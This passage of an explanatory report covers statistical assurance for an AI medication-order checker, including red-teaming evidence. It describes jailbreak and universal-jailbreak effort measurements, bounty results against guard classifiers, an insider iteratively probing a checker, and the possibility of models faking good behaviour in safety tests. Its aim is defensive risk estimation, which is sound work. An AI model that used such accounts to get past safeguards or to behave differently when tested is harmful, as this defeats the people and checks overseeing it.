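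### When the average hides a group

A 1% limit on the average miss rate does little to limit the miss rate for any small group of patients. If 2% of dangerous orders are for patients on dialysis, the checker could miss 30% of those orders and 0.4% of the rest, and its average would still be about 1%. A group's miss rate can be as high as the overall limit divided by the group's share of dangerous orders, which here is 1% / 2%, or 50%.

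*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) found this problem in AI agents that send emails and make payments. An attacker who changes the recipient of a payment does far more harm than one who changes the wording of a message, but recipients, accounts and similar fields made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on violations across all fields could therefore allow violations in about 8% of these high-harm fields. In one benchmark with a 10% limit, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, yet every attack on the high-harm fields got through.

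*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. The predicted ranges contained the true outcome more often than guaranteed for most patients and less often for high-risk minorities, and the two errors cancelled out in the average.

The usual remedy is a separate threshold for each group, but each group then needs enough cases of its own. With *n* cases, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1). A 1% limit for dialysis patients therefore requires 99 dangerous orders, which would take the hospital almost three years to collect. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 calibration cases for passwords and other credentials, far too few for a 1% limit, so they pooled the rarest groups. Pooled groups lose their separate guarantees. The hospital could instead apply the strictest group's threshold to everyone and accept more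 false alarms.

### When new cases differ from the calibration data

New drugs and new languages break exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct the threshold with weights like those above, provided the hospital knows how the mix of orders has changed and every kind of order in the new mix could have appeared in the old sample.

Without a correction, the guarantee can fail badly. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, used one dataset to set thresholds for withholding doubtful answers, then applied them to another dataset, in tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. Errors exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold as results come in also failed in 14. When the data changed gradually, that method cut violations from 60% to 4%. However, it requires knowing whether each released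 answer was right, and a hospital seldom finds out whether the orders its checker passes were right.

A change in the inputs is easier to detect, because detecting it needs no labels. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that monitors streams of prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It compares the model's internal responses to the last ten prompts with those to each known method of attack, and raises an alarm if no known method fits for three steps in a row. It detected 46% of unfamiliar sources. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%, but old prompts influence its results for longer. Both versions need access to the model's internal numbers, which an online service may not provide.

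The hospital can start with a simpler rule that sends a pharmacist every order for a drug that wasn't in the test. That rule would catch the transplant drugs but not a new way of writing "every day". Neither approach would detect the new dose limit for older patients, because the orders look the same as before.

### What a frozen model has to fix

Even if the orders stay the same, the evidence applies only to the checker that produced it. For a language model, the hospital has to fix and record more than the weights:

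- the numerical precision of the weights, since compressing a model to run faster can change its verdicts
- the prompt, and the template that inserts the order and the patient's record
- the drug database and any other reference material the model reads
- the threshold and the sampling settings
- the serving software and hardware
- what the ordering software does if the model times out or returns a garbled verdict

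According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' report, compression needs the same careful risk analysis as any other modification. Leaving the drug database unchanged would become dangerous as new warnings appear, so the hospital has to keep updating it and treat each update as a change to the checker.

Suppliers can make it impossible to freeze the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers may update a hosted model without telling its users, so the version in service may no longer be the one that passed the test. The new version may well be better on average, but if it agrees with the old one on 99.9% of dangerous orders and lets the rest through, it adds 1.8 leaks a year, more than the hospital's whole allowance.

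A contract can require a fixed version and notice of changes. The hospital can also send the same 200 orders every night and compare the answers. It should compare scores as well as verdicts, because an update that changes one verdict in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of changing any of the 200 verdicts but will probably shift many of the scores. This check works best if the service gives the same output for the same input.

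### When old evidence supports a new version

Some changes leave the evidence largely intact. If the hospital moves the checker to a new server and a large replay gives exactly the same scores, it can reasonably keep the old results. If the hospital lowers the threshold and changes nothing else, the checker will still block everything it blocked before, so the evidence on misses still applies and only the false alarms need a new test.

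New weights or a new prompt can change any verdict, so the old results no longer establish the miss probability. If nobody used the 5,470 labelled test orders to build the new version, and they still resemble current orders, the hospital can run them all again and treat the result as a fresh test. This takes about three hours at two seconds an order. This reuse differs from the case in the previous section, where developers repaired the misses that the test had revealed.

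The orders have to stay secret for this to work. A supplier that receives them through its online service might store them and train on them. Repeated use also weakens the test, because a bad version has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the hospital tries ten bad versions, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%. Jawad and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their search for prompts by limiting how much information the search can get from the certification data, and stopping the search when it reaches that limit.

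As a further check, the hospital can run the new version over last year's 365,000 logged drafts and ask pharmacists to read only those that the old version blocked and the new one passes. This finds new misses without labeling every draft, but it can't find misses that both versions share. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve plans for such updates in advance.

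### Auditing the orders that passed

The hospital soon learns about false alarms, because a pharmacist reads every blocked order. An order that the safeguard wrongly allows goes to the patient. If the patient gets worse, the staff may blame the illness, and if nothing happens, nobody looks into it. A year without reported misses is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

To estimate the number of misses, pharmacists can audit a random sample of the orders that passed. If they read a fraction *f* of those orders and recognize every dangerous one, the total number of misses is about the number they find divided by *f*. If they find none in a year, they can be 95% confident that the average is below 3/*f* misses a year.

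If the hospital audits a 10% sample, about 100 orders a day, a year with no leaks found supports a claim of fewer than 30 leaks in total. That limit is far above one, but the audit can still reveal a serious deterioration. The checker with a 1% miss probability leaks 18 orders a year, and the audit would find about two of them. After the hospital adds the new drugs and the new language, the audit would find about 14 a year, or one every four weeks.

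Pharmacists can find more misses by concentrating on orders that only just passed, much as banks sample transactions just below their alert thresholds. Suppose they read the 2% of passed orders with the highest danger scores and a random 1% of the rest, which is about 10,900 orders a year instead of 36,500. If 12 of the 18 leaks are in the top 2%, they find all 12. The checker gave the other six low danger scores, and the random sample would find one of those about every 17 years. If the 1% sample contains no leaks, that shows only that there are fewer than 300 a year among the lower-scoring orders. The method is therefore useful for finding misses to learn from, but it is weak evidence that the total is low.

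### Connecting the safety case to live measurements

A dynamic safety case links its claims to measurements that staff or software keep up to date. Lee and colleagues propose such links for AI systems in general. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a way to automate them. Each claim has a machine-readable record with the measured value, the test conditions and a cryptographic hash of the model file, which is a short code that changes if the file does. Before a release, software compares the records with a written policy and blocks the release if they don't comply.

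For the medication checker, the links might look like this:

| Claim | Measurement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The tested checker is in service | File hash, or nightly scores on 200 fixed orders | If anything differs, pharmacists review all orders until the old version is back or the new one has passed |
| Current orders resemble the test orders | Share of orders for drugs or in languages missing from the test | Send these orders to pharmacists and collect new test cases |
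| There are about five dangerous orders a day | Dangerous orders that pharmacists confirm among those blocked | If the number rises, recalculate the expected leaks |
| The checker leaks at most one order a year | Random audit of 10% of passed orders | Investigate one miss; withdraw the claim after two in a year |

The hospital can calculate the limits in the last row. If the checker leaks an average of one order a year, the audit has about a 10% chance of finding a miss each year and a 0.5% chance of finding two. Two misses in one year are therefore strong evidence against the claim. However, a checker that leaks ten orders a year would also stay below the limit of two in about three years out of four. The hospital still has to rely mainly on the test before deployment to support its claim of one leak a year, and use the audit to detect much larger failures.

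## Safeguards that people try to defeat

So far, every dangerous order has been an accident, drafted by the AI assistant without regard to whether the checker would catch it. Now suppose a member of the hospital's staff is stealing opioids and needs the checker to pass orders that it should block. The thief tries different orders until one gets through, then places a similar one every week. The checker may still miss only 1 in 1,825 of the assistant's errors, but it misses all of the thief's weekly orders, so about 53 dangerous orders get through each year instead of one.

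A miss probability applies only to one operational profile, and an opponent changes the profile by choosing orders that the checker misses. A clean test on 5,470 randomly drawn orders gives little protection against such an opponent. A blind spot that accounts for one dangerous order in a million will almost certainly not show up in the test, but someone who looks for it may find it.

The miss probability also doesn't show how long the search would take. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,825 chance of getting through, the thief would have even odds of succeeding within 1,265 attempts. A script that submitted one every two seconds would need about 42 minutes. A doctor who had to type each order under their own name would probably be fired before making that many attempts.

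Developers who expect attacks measure the time, skill and money someone would need to get dangerous help from a model despite its safeguards. They hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, and record what the team gets and how long it takes. A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a field, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

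### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guard models that stop Anthropic's Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through. The name comes from the "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics that the developers gave a language model so it could write training examples.

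Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten harmful questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. A language model graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. The researchers estimate from usage logs and participants' reports that the attackers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

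None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of the unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that standard. At full detail, no report answered more than five.

This is a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could hardly have sold it. The researchers then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. However, this version covered only chemical weapons, and the paid attackers, who had spent thousands of hours on the prototype, never tried to defeat it.

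Two problems in the test had little to do with the classifiers. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. A hospital could have the same problem if its checker blocked an order and the ordering software released it anyway. The other problem was the grading. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, because participants found it easier to satisfy the grader than to defeat the classifiers. This made the safeguard look weaker than it was, unlike the error of a grader that overlooks misses.

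### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first had people attack the previous design again, with the classifiers set to refuse far less ordinary traffic than the prototype had. The attackers had eight target questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities. Four of these answered all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

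The researchers then developed three new versions. In the final one, a first check that takes very little compute reads Claude's internal numbers and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate guard model. The software then combines the scores from the first check and the guard model.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
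|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One guard model that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two guard models in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version costs far less to run, and it combines the best test result with a false-alarm rate that a company can accept. The evidence that it is harder to defeat is weaker than it appears from the table. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the previous design, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that the queries are independent, but attackers learn from each failure.

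People spent 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability. The person who found it needed 30 hours, so the total doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to find one. If that person had published the vulnerability, everyone else could have used it almost immediately.

The results also depend on who attacks the system. No participant in the bounty programme found a single jailbreak that got the system with two guard models in sequence to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did, although Cunningham and colleagues report that they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

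### How the effort has changed

The British government's AI Security Institute attacks companies' models by arrangement with them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, though the effort required had risen sharply in some cases. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. On the second, experts had to develop a new one, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

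Safeguards have improved, but over a narrow range of subjects. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that defeating safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A hospital therefore can't use a supplier's figure for biological weapons as evidence about medication orders. It also can't assume that a more capable model is harder to fool. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the work that companies put into them.

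Later figures are hard to compare with these because they cover other subjects or use other units. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The research group FAR.AI measures the effort in dollars. It tested four leading models for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The cost differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

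Seven hours is one working day for an expert. The institute expects a novice to take far longer, but whether that is enough to stop them depends on their goal and how much time they are willing to spend.

### A safety case built on effort

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses measurements of effort to estimate risk, meaning the expected large-scale harm that the AI assistant adds. The threat comes from novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Each attempt to cause harm takes a novice more than two weeks.

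Apart from the safeguards staying in place, the top claim that risk stays below a threshold depends on three main claims:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- The tests of the safeguards don't understate the risk, either now or a month ahead.
- The developer corrects any problem within a month of a warning.

To show that the tests don't understate the risk, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer them, in any order and with any wording. They may submit as many answers as they like, within a rate limit, and learn the score of each one. The developer plots the number of requests each red teamer gets fulfilled against the hours spent. One person's curve might reach two requests after 20 hours and five after 60. Another's might stay at zero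 for 30 hours and then rise sharply because that person has found a universal jailbreak. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer times.

The developer measures account bans separately, since a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend little time testing anything else. In the main test, a red teamer whom the system would have banned keeps the account, but the developer adds hours to their total time. A second red team works out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't use.

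### The uplift model

The curves show how much safeguards slow people down. The uplift model estimates how much harm the assistant still adds, which is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

Each risk multiplies the number of attempts a year, *a*, by the damage from a success, *D*, and the average chance of success:

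$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt \qquad R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *f(t)* describes how much time novices are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. Experts estimate the curve without AI, and a second curve, *p*<sub>pre</sub>, for an assistant with no safeguards. The red-team results turn that second curve into the one for the guarded assistant:

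$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

A novice who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to get through *r* requests without safeguards, and an extra *E(r)* days with them.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage. Half of the novices give up after 30 days and half after 90. Without AI, the chance of success grows by 0.01 percentage points a day. With an unguarded assistant and one request a day, it grows by 0.05 points. The developer's threshold is $2 million of added harm a year.

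| Situation | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Expected harm a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.3% | 0.9% | $6 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1.5% | 4.5% | $30 million | $24 million |
| Each request takes three extra days | 0.375% | 1.125% | $7.5 million | $1.5 million |
| A universal jailbreak takes ten days to find | 1.0% | 4.0% | $25 million | $19 million |

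In the third row, each request takes four days instead of one, so a novice with 30 days gets only as far as someone using the assistant without safeguards gets in seven and a half, and the assistant meets the threshold. In the last row, the novice spends ten days finding a universal jailbreak and then works at full speed for the remaining 20 or 80 days, so most of the risk remains. Ten days is much longer than the seven hours that the institute's experts needed, but it offers little protection against someone who has three months. This is why both Anthropic studies concentrate on universal jailbreaks, and why developers need to detect and fix them quickly.

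The baseline has to use the success curve without AI. If the developer mistakenly used the curve for the unguarded assistant, the baseline would be $30 million, and every row of the table would appear to meet the threshold.

The last equation also needs a correction when evasion is very slow. If each request took nine extra days, the equation would give an expected harm of $3 million, which is less than the expected harm without the assistant. A novice who was slowed down that much would stop using the assistant, so the developer should never let the estimated chance of success fall below the chance without AI.

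### Three months to breach, one month to respond

Safeguards may weaken after release, when many more people can attack them. Clymer and colleagues therefore add three policies. The developer tests the assistant before release and holds it back if the estimated risk is too high. The red team keeps working while the assistant is in use and watches social media and black markets for jailbreaks. If a test predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

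A simulation tests the one-month limit. Novices start their attempts at random times while the safeguards hold. Then a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. Risk doesn't jump immediately, because novices still need time to finish their attempts, but attempts already under way progress faster. With the example settings, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. If the developer takes a month to respond, that leaves about two months to notice the problem.

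Clymer and colleagues call the one month arbitrary and use it to represent however long a developer expects to need. The three months depend just as much on the chosen settings, mainly how long attempts take and how far below the threshold the risk started. In the invented example, the assistant adds $1.5 million of harm a year, and the threshold is $2 million. When the safeguards fail, a novice gets as much done in one day as they previously did in four. Each day then raises the average chance of success by 0.0375 percentage points, which adds $375,000 to the yearly rate of harm. The assistant breaches the threshold on the second day, and after a month the added harm is nearly $13 million a year.

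A developer that wants a month to respond therefore needs a large margin below its threshold on the day of release. The developer can use the simulation to work out how large, provided the settings are realistic.

Developers sometimes hold a model back, even though doing so is expensive. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

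### Are red teamers better than real attackers?

In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues assume that red teamers are, on average, more competent than novices, and that they have good incentives and at least the same resources as novices. They would hire people with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them for results, drop the weakest performers and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company.

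Such a red team would very probably beat a typical novice working alone. But one skilled stranger can publish a jailbreak that thousands of novices then copy, so the average novice's skill matters less than the skill of the best person willing to share. The proposed remedy is to let the red team search for published jailbreaks and buy them, as a novice could. This works for jailbreaks that circulate openly, but a small group might keep one to itself for months.

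Incentives are also hard to get right. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its 2025 programme, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with more incentive, since they could earn payouts for answers with only half the detail of an unguarded model's. A novice may also be able to afford an attack. FAR.AI puts the cost at $14,000, less than half of the $30,000 that a novice in the safety case may have.

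In the invented example, a modest error can push the added harm over the limit. If real novices need two extra days per request instead of three, the harm rises from $1.5 million to $4 million a year, twice the limit.

### Are the test requests representative?

Some requests get past a safeguard much more easily than others. In Anthropic's 2025 test, only four reports answered the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest. A developer could therefore make the same safeguard look strong or weak by choosing different questions. The AI Security Institute has also found that some models answer certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, in subjects where they refuse other requests.

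Clymer and colleagues suggest that the proportion of requests at each stage should match what a real attacker would need, and that the people who build the safeguards shouldn't see the requests. If there are too many routes to harm to cover, the developer can test tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. The developer needs separate evidence for this inference, because a guard model may perform much better on one subject than on another.

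When a subject is dangerous, developers may not want to show red teamers the real questions, so they use safer substitutes. They then have to show that the safeguards work just as well on the real questions.

### Are the experts' numbers cautious enough?

Nobody has good statistics on how many novices will attempt a rare, large-scale crime each year, but the added harm in the model is proportional to that number. In the invented example, the assistant passes with 10 attempts a year and fails with 14, and the developer can't use red-teaming to find out which number is right.

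In the published case, the only evidence given for the experts' numbers, the set of requests and the uplift model's simplifying assumptions is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false, though developers can make all of them conservative. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but warn against relying on it when small changes in the settings would change the conclusion.

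The simulation assumes that the rate of attempts stays constant after a jailbreak appears, but a widely publicized jailbreak might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. It seems difficult to make this assumption conservative. A developer could assume a tenfold increase, but might then have to withdraw the assistant each time someone posted a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues also note that estimates that are too cautious may "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

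The case also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The paper argued in May 2025 that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Developers have to recheck this for each more capable model.

### When one leaked action is enough

The method assumes that harm is slow, which limits where it applies. Clymer and colleagues consider projects that take weeks or months and require many answers from the assistant. They say this kind of case is difficult to make when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

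Hospitals and banks face exactly that kind of threat. A single lethal order can kill a patient, and a single payment can empty an account. Several premises fail as a result:

- **Many requests.** The attacker needs only one success, so a universal jailbreak is no longer the right thing to look for. The relevant figure is the time until the first dangerous action gets through. By that standard, Anthropic's 2025 prototype did badly even though it refused 44% of traffic, since more than 30 reports got a usable answer to the easiest question.
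- **Time to respond.** A fix after a month, or even after an hour, protects only the next victim. The three-month delay in the simulation comes from unfinished attempts, and here an attempt is over as soon as the order or payment goes through.
- **Novice attackers.** A thief on the hospital's staff may know its drugs, its procedures and the checker's habits better than an outside red team does. Fraud against banks can be a profession.

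Instead of estimating how much time a novice would invest, a bank can compare the cost of an attack with its payoff. If defeating the safeguard costs $14,000 and one fraudulent payment brings in $500,000, the attack is worthwhile even if it fails 30 times out of 31. A criminal group may treat an effort that would discourage a hobbyist as a normal business expense.

Both organizations have an advantage over a public chatbot, because they know who is using the system and can investigate blocked actions. Suppose each of the thief's attempts has a 2% chance of passing the checker, and pharmacists have a 10% chance of catching the thief after each blocked attempt. The thief then has about a 17% chance of getting an order through before being caught. A checker that passes only 1% of attempts would reduce this to about 9%. Keeping the old checker but raising the chance of catching the thief after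 each blocked attempt to 50% would reduce it to about 4%.

A red team can test this too, if the hospital lets it work under ordinary staff accounts without telling the pharmacists, and keeps any order that passes from reaching a patient. The hospital would record how many attempts each tester made before the first success and before someone became suspicious. It would still need the 5,470 random orders, because the assistant makes accidental errors whether or not anyone is stealing.

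## Combining safeguards and limiting how much rests on the model

A hospital that can't show that one checker misses fewer than 1 in 1,825 dangerous orders might install two. A supplier could argue that if each misses 1% of them, both will miss the same order only once in 10,000, or about one leak every five and a half years. This calculation assumes that the checkers fail independently, meaning that a miss by the first doesn't make a miss by the second more likely.

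Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for a shared reason. Suppose a tenth of each checker's misses come from causes that defeat both, such as an abbreviation that neither has learned. The probability that both miss an order is then:

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.00108$$

About 1 dangerous order in 900 would get through, or two a year. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of these failures, so adding more checkers with the same weakness would hardly help. Even a hundred would let through 1 dangerous order in 1,000.

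### Why hard cases defeat several checkers

Two checkers can miss the same orders without sharing any particular flaw. It is enough that some orders are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed in the 1980s for programs that separate teams write from one specification. As before, *P(x)* is the share of dangerous orders like *x*, *p(x)* the chance of missing one, and *q* the overall miss probability. Assume that, for any given order, one checker's result gives no information about the other's. Both then miss order *x* with probability *p(x)*², and the average over all orders is:

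$$q_{\text{both}} = \sum_x P(x)\,p(x)^2 = q^2 + \sum_x P(x)\,\bigl(p(x)-q\bigr)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the difficulty. It is zero if every order is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and joint misses are more common than *q*².

The same formula applies to a second call to the same model with sampling switched on. Suppose the checker misses 1% of dangerous orders 90% of the time and the rest 0.1% of the time:

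| Arrangement | Miss probability | Leaks a year |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.999% | 18.2 |
| Two calls, block if either blocks | 0.810% | 14.8 |
| Ten calls, block if any blocks | 0.349% | 6.4 |
| Three calls, majority vote | 0.972% | 17.7 |
| Two calls, if misses were independent | 0.010% | 0.2 |

The second call removes only about 19% of the misses. The hospital would need 28 calls per order to get below one leak a year, and each extra call could also block a harmless order. A majority vote barely helps, because at least two of the three calls miss a hard order 97% of the time. Repeating the call doesn't help at all when sampling is switched off.

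Failures can be just as unevenly spread across real medical questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. On average, 12% of the models' answers could seriously harm a patient, but on the 15 worst questions the share was 53% to 97%. Asking a model repeatedly and taking its most common answer changed the results by less than one percentage point.

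### Separate programmers, same mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of independence. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

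Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' mathematics, not to the specification.

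In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as programmers. Among 48 programs, they counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common shared mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped because it removed errors that only one program made, though not errors that several programs shared. When three programs voted, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst trio.

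### How often language models fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards missed the same cases on a task similar to the hospital's. Several language models and a set of 174 text-matching rules judged 560 dangerous actions of the kind an AI agent might propose.

| Pair | Misses of each alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
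|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each language model in the first row also missed about half of what the other missed. If the hospital's two checkers each missed 1% of dangerous orders and their misses overlapped as much, about nine dangerous orders a year would get past both.

These two models came from the same company, but Yang found no clear advantage in pairing models from different companies. Pairing a model with the rules worked much better because the rules work in a different way. However, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for. Yang detected no link between the rules' failures and the models' failures, but the data can't rule out a weak one. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write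 an action that matches none of them.

Studies of other tasks also find large overlaps. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while chance would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A hospital that upgrades both of its checkers may therefore end up with a pair whose errors are more similar.

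How often models are wrong on the same cases matters more for a checker that only passes or blocks orders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models counted as about 3.5 independent ones. People's errors seem to be less correlated. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models have correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

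Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that an order is safe. In Wind and colleagues' tests, groups of three models unanimously chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The hospital could use a lone correct dissent by blocking an order whenever any model flags it, but if 15 checkers each blocked a different 1% of harmless orders, pharmacists would have about 149 false alarms a day.

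Part of the overlap comes from hard cases, and part may come from similar training. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) proposes measuring a case's difficulty by how many other models fail on it, and treating only the remaining overlap as dependence. Using a similar method, Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the overlap to difficulty, depending on the details. The number of leaks is the same whatever the cause, but the remedies differ. A model with different training may help with overlap caused by similar training, while hard cases may need more information or a person.

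### When a second checker earns credit

Credit is the amount of risk reduction that an assessor lets the argument attribute to a component. A second checker earns it by catching orders that the first one misses:

$$q_{\text{both}} = q_1 \times (\text{share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses})$$

Suppose tests show that the first checker misses at most 1% of dangerous orders, and the second catches all 59 in a random sample of those misses. The hospital can then be 95% confident that the second checker misses fewer than 5% of the orders the first misses. Multiplying 1% by 5% gives a combined miss rate of 1 in 2,000, which meets the target.

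However, a checker that misses 1% of dangerous orders has to read about 5,900 of them to produce 59 misses. The hospital could instead test the pair as a single safeguard, which takes 5,470 dangerous orders without a joint miss. Splitting the claim saves work only if someone has already collected the first checker's misses, perhaps from many hospitals. Adding a second checker makes the system more likely to pass the test without shortening it.

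The hospital can't avoid this work by assuming independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify that assumption at extremely low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak.

Using a model from a different developer is not enough to earn credit for independence. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used patterns in the ordinary writing of 38 models to estimate how much the models differ from one another. Their measure of joint failure, on which zero means that models fail together no more often than chance would predict, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore help, but some overlap in failures remains.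 The hospital would have to measure that overlap on its own orders, and again after each update.

Giving checkers different data can help more. If different orders are hard for two checkers, the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance, which can be zero or negative. For example, if an allergy appears only in the family doctor's records, two models that read only the hospital's record will both miss it, however different their training. A checker that reads the family doctor's records can catch it, so the assurance case should give that checker credit for such allergies. The case shouldn't automatically give it credit for overdoses, because both checkers detect those from the same line of text.

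Adding a second checker does not compensate for a mistake in the definition of a dangerous order that both checkers use. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this point about specifications in general. If the chief pharmacist's definition omits a newly discovered drug interaction, checkers from ten developers may all apply the definition correctly and still pass an order with that interaction.

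### A simple limit around the model

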